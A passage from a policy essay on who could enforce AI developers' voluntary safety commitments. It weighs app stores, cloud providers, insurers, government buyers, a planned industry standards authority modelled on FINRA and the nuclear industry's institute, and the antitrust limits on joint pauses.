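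The voluntary schemes seem to have influenced the content of the laws more than their timing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills shifted from liability towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047, and CSIS found that strict bills failed while bills closer to industry practice passed. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all leave out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had also weakened SB 53. Companies had made safety frameworks look normal and an outside veto look extreme, which helped legislators pass a law quickly but made a stronger one harder to pass.

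Auditing is the main exception, because a law seems to have prepared the way for a voluntary commitment. Illinois made auditing compulsory in July 2026, and that September six developers promised to use external auditors. The large developers would have needed auditors by 2028 anyway, so the promise was a smaller commitment than it would have been a year earlier.

Developers also now support some legislation. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53. OpenAI had already endorsed the shared state rules as the basis for a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A national company spends less on complying with one set of moderate rules than with many different ones, and the single set binds its rivals too.

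Anthropic's draft federal bill combines these motives. Anthropic had been circulating the confidential text in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

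A company that wanted no law would have had little reason to draft one, but if Anthropic had wanted the strongest available law, it could have supported the existing bill. The draft looks like an attempt to pre-empt a strict law with a mild one instead of a voluntary programme. Unless it removed stronger protections such as the Illinois audits, the mild law would still be better for the public than the Joint Commitment, because a court could enforce it.

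California may soon provide a clearer test. In early December Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development with what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits". Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a legal waiting period before companies use much stronger models to build the next ones, so the company will have to decide whether to support a state that wants to restrain the whole industry.

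## Who could refuse an AI developer that breaks its promise

Film studios and comics publishers followed their industry codes while theatres and wholesalers turned away products without a seal, and game ratings spread because console makers refused unrated games. AI developers will probably need a similar gatekeeper if they are to keep their promises after the politicians who asked for them leave office. That gatekeeper would have to be a business that could cut a developer off and would gain more than it lost by doing so.

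The gain from refusing an AI developer is harder to find. A wholesaler that refused one horror comic gave up a tiny part of its trade and avoided trouble with local campaigners. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each is a very large customer or supplier of the businesses that might refuse it.

| Candidate | Can it refuse? | Does it gain by refusing? | Has it done so? |
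|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | Yes, for phone apps | Little, and it risks a lawsuit | Both large stores kept Grok in 2026 |
| Cloud providers | Yes, if the developer rents its computers | Rarely; some own shares in developers | No known case over AI safety |
| Business customers | Yes, each for itself | Yes, when their own data or work is at risk | Yes, over data leaks |
| Advertisers | Only where the product carries advertisements | Yes, when bad publicity would reach their brand | They left X in 2023, for reasons unrelated to AI |
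| Insurers | They can refuse cover, which developers may do without | Yes | Some have begun to exclude AI claims |
| Government buyers | Yes | It depends on what the officials want | Yes, over a developer's limits on use |

### App stores and Grok

Apple and Google run the main stores for phone apps, and both can remove an app at short notice. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, they dropped Parler, a social network where some users had called for violence. Apple let it back that spring after Parler changed its moderation, which is how a gatekeeper's sanction is supposed to work.

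Grok, xAI's chatbot, was a harder case. From late December 2025, people on the social network X, which xAI owned, used Grok to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. On 9 January 2026, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok until xAI fixed the problem. The stores' rules already banned such material. The senators pointed out that a few months earlier, after the government complained, the stores had acted quickly against apps that tracked immigration officers.

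Both apps stayed in both stores. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. In mid-January xAI said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes. Apple and Google may have pressed xAI in private, but the visible pressure came from governments.

Removing Grok would have been much riskier for the stores than removing Parler. xAI was already suing Apple for allegedly favouring ChatGPT in the App Store, and Google sells a rival chatbot, so either company would have been accused of using safety as an excuse to hurt a competitor. Removal would also have achieved less, since anyone could still reach Grok through a web browser.

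Even a strict app store could enforce only some of the promises AI developers have made. Apple can see that a chatbot produces illegal pictures, but not how well a company guards its model weights or whether it ran its tests on time.

### A film rating for chatbots

An age rating would give app stores a simple rule, and some versions already exist. Apple bases each app's age rating on a questionnaire that the developer fills in, and since 2025 it has told developers to consider what a chatbot in the app might produce. Common Sense Media, a charity that reviews films and games for parents, publishes its own risk ratings of AI products.

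In October 2025, Meta announced that the PG-13 movie standard would guide what teenagers saw on Instagram, and soon said the same of its AI characters. The Motion Picture Association, which controls the mark, told Meta to stop using it and objected that Meta's system had nothing to do with its rating board. This is a small example of why a rating body has to defend its label, since Meta wanted the trust that parents place in PG-13 without involving the board that assigns it.

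A board can rate a film after one viewing because every audience sees the same thing, but a chatbot answers each person differently and changes with each update. Its rating would have to cover a range of behaviour and expire when the model changed. Chatbots would also normally have hidden content, which caused a scandal when hobbyists found it in *San Andreas*.

An age rating also covers only what a child might see. The Seoul commitments are about abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, which have little to do with the user's age. A label could instead grade a model by its dangerous abilities, roughly as Anthropic's safety levels do, if someone other than the developer assigned the grade. But buyers who want the strongest model might take a high grade as a recommendation, much as the X rating became a selling point for pornography.

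### Cloud companies and chip makers

Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from larger companies. A cloud provider that cut off either one could stop it from training models and serving customers, which is more than any theatre chain could do to a studio.

Cloud companies have withdrawn services from other customers. Amazon stopped hosting Parler within days of the app stores' decision. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. But neither customer accounted for much of its provider's revenue.

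Large AI developers bring cloud providers a great deal of revenue, and the providers have also invested in them. Weber and Levesque (2025), in *Cloud and Competition Policy*, review an FTC report on three of these partnerships, which linked Microsoft to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google to Anthropic. The FTC found that the cloud companies held financial stakes in the developers, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. A provider that refused to serve its partner would therefore lose revenue and damage its investment.

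Shared ownership doesn't always prevent enforcement. The Hollywood studios owned the theatres that upheld the film code, but they had agreed to act together, and each gained when the others kept to the code. If a cloud provider alone refused a developer, it would lose the business to a rival provider, and the developer would carry on.

Google, Meta and xAI run large data centres of their own, so cloud providers couldn't stop them by refusing to rent them computing power. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, comes closer to being unavoidable. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has shown no interest in refusing to supply developers that break their promises. In September 2026 he called talk of AI destroying humanity "irresponsible", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

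### Business customers and advertisers

Companies that buy AI services refuse them when they are at risk themselves. Samsung barred its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Business buyers also seem to get developers to disclose more, as the Stanford transparency scores suggested.

A customer has much less reason to punish a developer for a risk that falls on strangers, and may even prefer the product with weaker safeguards. According to a Fortune report listed by Kahn (2026) in *A FINRA for AI?*, Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model while defending itself against what turned out to be OpenAI's models, because the safeguards on American models got in the way. The example is awkward because Hugging Face was the victim and had a good reason to want a model that would examine malicious code, but the American developers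 still lost a customer because of a careful safeguard.

Advertisers became relevant only recently, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Several large companies, including IBM and Disney, stopped advertising on X in November 2023 after its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed an antisemitic post and a watchdog found advertisements beside pro-Nazi material. Advertisers could do the same to an AI company that depended on them, but OpenAI earns most of its money from subscriptions and businesses, and Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. Like the sponsors of 1950s television, advertisers would also care mainly about what appeared next to their names, so they would worry about a chatbot that insults users but not about a secret lapse in weight security.

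### Insurers and the laboratory they paid for

Of the businesses considered here, only insurers lose money directly when a product does harm. Their best precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which the electrical engineer William Merrill founded in Chicago in 1894 with backing from fire insurers. New electric lighting was setting buildings on fire. The laboratory tested wires and fittings and listed those that passed. Insurers, local inspectors and eventually shops came to expect its mark, though no general law required manufacturers to have it.

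The arrangement worked partly because fires were common enough that insurers could count them, find out which equipment caused them, and charge less for a building with safer wiring. A laboratory could also repeat a test on a length of wire and get the same result.

Ordinary AI claims, such as those over a chatbot giving a customer wrong advice, might follow the same course. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents and offers cover tied to an audit against it. But in late 2025 several other American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, and the industry's main supplier of standard policy wording issued exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

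An insurer can refuse an AI developer by excluding its risks from cover, but the developer can still release a model without insurance. Large developers can pay ordinary claims themselves, and they have too little reason to insure against the worst risks even at a fair price. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A fair premium for full cover is 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million. If the company has assets of $50 billion, the most it can lose is $50 billion, so going uninsured costs it an expected 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million. The company saves $50 million by going uninsured because victims would bear the other $50 billion of damage.

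A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance, as most American states require of drivers, would change that. Insurers would then have to decide which developers to cover and on what terms, and would want those developers inspected. Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. Insurers would have the same difficulty when pricing policies.

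### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments have supported other labels, such as Energy Star, through their purchasing. In 2026 the U.S. federal government, the country's largest buyer, instead used its purchasing power to get rid of an AI developer's restrictions.

The Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In early 2026 the department insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic kept the two limits, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage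 by an adversary. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

The government's position had some merit. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and officials did not want a supplier adding its own rules in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with what AI made possible and that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. It sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

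The dispute was over limits on how a customer could use a model, not the safety tests and pauses in Anthropic's policy. Still, the case shows that a developer can keep a restriction despite severe consequences, and that a competitor can quickly take its place. The public response partly made up for the company's loss, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend.

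Officials had also shown little interest in punishing the other kind of failure. On 12 January, while xAI was under investigation over Grok's images, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks.

### A standards body planned by three developers

If no existing business has both the power and the motive to refuse a developer that breaks its promise, the developers could create an enforcer themselves, as the film studios and game publishers did. The joint body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could become one.

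The idea comes from Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026. He proposed a federally supervised body, funded mostly by industry, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their strongest models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown. Amodei wanted something stronger at the time, a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, which could block releases from the day the agency opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

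The standards body now planned has no government supervisor. A draft executive order that would have created one stalled for lack of support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to settle on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

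The fullest account of the plan is in Chinese, in 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises reporting by the technology news site The Information. The authority would:

- support testing by outsiders before a model's release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
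- certify independent auditors.

The Joint Commitment does not define an independent auditor, and a process for certifying auditors would supply a definition. Making the old promises more specific could matter as much, since Google and OpenAI relied on the vagueness of those promises in 2025 to defend late and missing reports.

The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some members of the group think it lacks the resources to do all the testing needed. Membership was also undecided. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably not include Meta and many open-source developers, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

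Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers "have not been set out", so it is unclear what it could do to a company that failed a test or ignored a rule. In late September the group was still discussing who might lead it and had not yet approached some of the people on its list. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported a hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

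### The brokers' regulator and the nuclear inspectors

The founders' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's body, enforces its standards differently.

| | Standards Authority (planned) | FINRA | Nuclear institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Undecided | Nearly all brokers that deal with the public, by law | Every operator of a US nuclear power plant |
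| Government's part | None planned | Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and reviews its penalties | Separate federal regulator can close a plant |
| Sanction | Not set out | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Poor rating before other chief executives; higher insurance premiums |
| Results | Undecided | It publishes disciplinary actions | It keeps ratings confidential |

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists writing and enforcing rules, licensing professionals and resolving disputes among FINRA's jobs. Its real power comes from the law, which requires brokers to be members if they deal with the public, so a broker that resigns or is expelled cannot keep doing so. The trade associations that Lenox studied had no such power over their members, and neither would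 the AI authority, so a developer that left could keep selling its models.

Even with that hold, FINRA has critics. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favoring the firms that fund it, and that a former head of enforcement thinks some large brokers find it cheaper to pay fines than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokers as "restricted", it labeled none, though a consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. The firm advises people in securities disputes, so it has an interest in finding fault, but it based its count on public records.

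If an industry body enforces only as strictly as it must to keep the government out, as DeMarzo's model predicts, an AI authority without a government supervisor should be laxer than FINRA. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who wants stricter rules, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but called for independent audits and a precise plan for making it mandatory.

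The nuclear institute shows that a body can work well without legal powers of its own. Plant operators created it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect each site, then grades what they find. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. An executive whose plant gets a bad grade therefore faces higher premiums and embarrassment in front of people whose opinion matters.

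The institute benefited from conditions that AI developers lack. Most utilities had local monopolies when it began, so a plant lost nothing by teaching its methods to another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and would be showing inspectors their most valuable secrets. The institute could also pass its assessments to the federal regulator, which gave plants a reason to heed its private warnings.

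In both nuclear power and AI, one firm's accident can hurt the whole industry. Utilities knew that another meltdown anywhere might close every plant in the country, and after the attack on Hugging Face the whole AI industry faced investigators and new bills. Europe also has a partial substitute for the nuclear regulator, since the Commission can now order a company to withdraw a model from the market. An authority willing to send the Commission its bad assessments would have a sanction without needing powers from Washington, but nothing in the reported plans suggests that its founders want this.

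### Models outside the scheme

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the closest AI equivalent of the specialist shops that weakened the comics code. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and a website that removes them cannot delete the copies people have already made.

A customer who finds a certified American model too restrictive can switch without accepting a much worse one. Kahn reports that the Chinese company Moonshot surprised investors in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A new model can also reach the whole world in a day, whereas comic shops took years to spread across the country.

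Most people, however, cannot run the largest open models on their own computers, so they rent access from a hosting company. That company could refuse to offer a model that had failed a test, which would preserve some control over access. This would restrict ordinary businesses more than a criminal group or foreign government with its own computers.

A legal requirement could close more of the gap. Hassabis would apply the tests to any sufficiently capable model sold in the United States, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Foreign developers that wanted American customers would have to take part. As Kahn points out, a state could still build a dangerous model for its own military and never offer it for sale. The authority as now planned would cover less, since it has no power over the American market and expects to leave Meta out at first.

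### Refusing together

A business that refuses a customer on its own rarely breaks antitrust law. Competitors run a much greater risk when they agree to refuse someone or to hold back their own products, and the film and television codes both ran into this problem.

The nearest recent example is the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which the World Federation of Advertisers set up in 2019. The alliance wrote common definitions of harmful online content so that large advertisers could avoid funding it. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several advertisers, alleging that they had used the alliance to organise an illegal boycott. The federation closed the alliance within days, before any court had ruled on the claim, saying that the legal costs had drained a small organisation. The alliance had described its standards as voluntary and had left each advertiser to decide where to spend.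 A cautious AI authority might try to protect itself in the same way.

The US government has since become more hostile to such groups. In 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic to merge only if they agreed not to steer clients' money away from publishers on political grounds.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how the law would treat a joint pause by AI developers. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without hearing the justification, and the standard example is an agreement to limit output. A pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or release products.

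The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. If each developer decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge in court. If the developers sign a contract to stop together, a court might condemn it outright. An arrangement in between, where each developer signs separately with the same auditor and the auditor calls the pause, is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still delay another company's product. The main difficulty Felstead identifies is that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

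Courts may not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members should not bid against each other on price because cheap engineering was dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages and separate suits by the states. A law requiring developers to stop at a certain threshold would largely remove the antitrust risk, because companies would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring.

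Developers have asked for less than that. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for antitrust permission so that rivals could slow down together. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

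Antitrust law leaves AI developers more room to cooperate on testing and standards than on pauses. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the debate over a waiver has made that room look smaller than it is. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), nearly all of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a special exemption from Congress, and one suggested that a standards organisation might work under current law. Most wanted guidance from the agencies, but there is little at present. The government withdrew its long-standing guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration and only began asking for views on new ones in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

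An authority that tests models and publishes the results, leaving each cloud company or customer to decide alone how to respond, therefore has a fair chance of surviving a lawsuit. An authority that told its members to stop supplying a company that failed the tests would face much greater legal risk. However, the legally safest design is also the weakest, unless a buyer or a law acts on the results.

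### Whether the founders would shut out rivals

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the cover of safety. The Straits Times reported that he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. The older schemes give his complaint some support, since computer game publishers and independent film producers raised similar objections to bodies that their larger rivals controlled.

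Rules can shut out rivals without naming them. If every tested model needs a large team to prepare its documents, a company with thousands of employees can easily afford one, while a small company may give up. The founders would also have an early say in which tests count and which auditors qualify, and could choose the ones they already use.

Hassabis replies that the rules would apply only to models above a capability threshold, so start-ups and universities would be exempt, and that any organisation could join by building a good enough model. This answers the charge where small companies are concerned, but it helps much less with a company just below the threshold, which would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with the founders.

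The critics have interests too. Cohere came last in SaferAI's grading of safety frameworks, so it would probably have to change more than most to meet a common standard. The current plan would bind the founders for a time while leaving Meta free, which would be unusual for a cartel. It looks more like the free-riding problem from the eight-firm example, in which the three companies would follow the rules and their competitors would share the better reputation.

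The charges of entrenchment and weakness conflict, because an authority that can't keep a model off the market can't keep out a competitor or stop a dangerous release. The risk of abuse would rise with the authority's power, which is a reason to give a public agency the final say over thresholds and exclusions, as the law does with FINRA's rules. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing association, worried that companies and officials sometimes set up a new body mainly to have an answer for people who are concerned.
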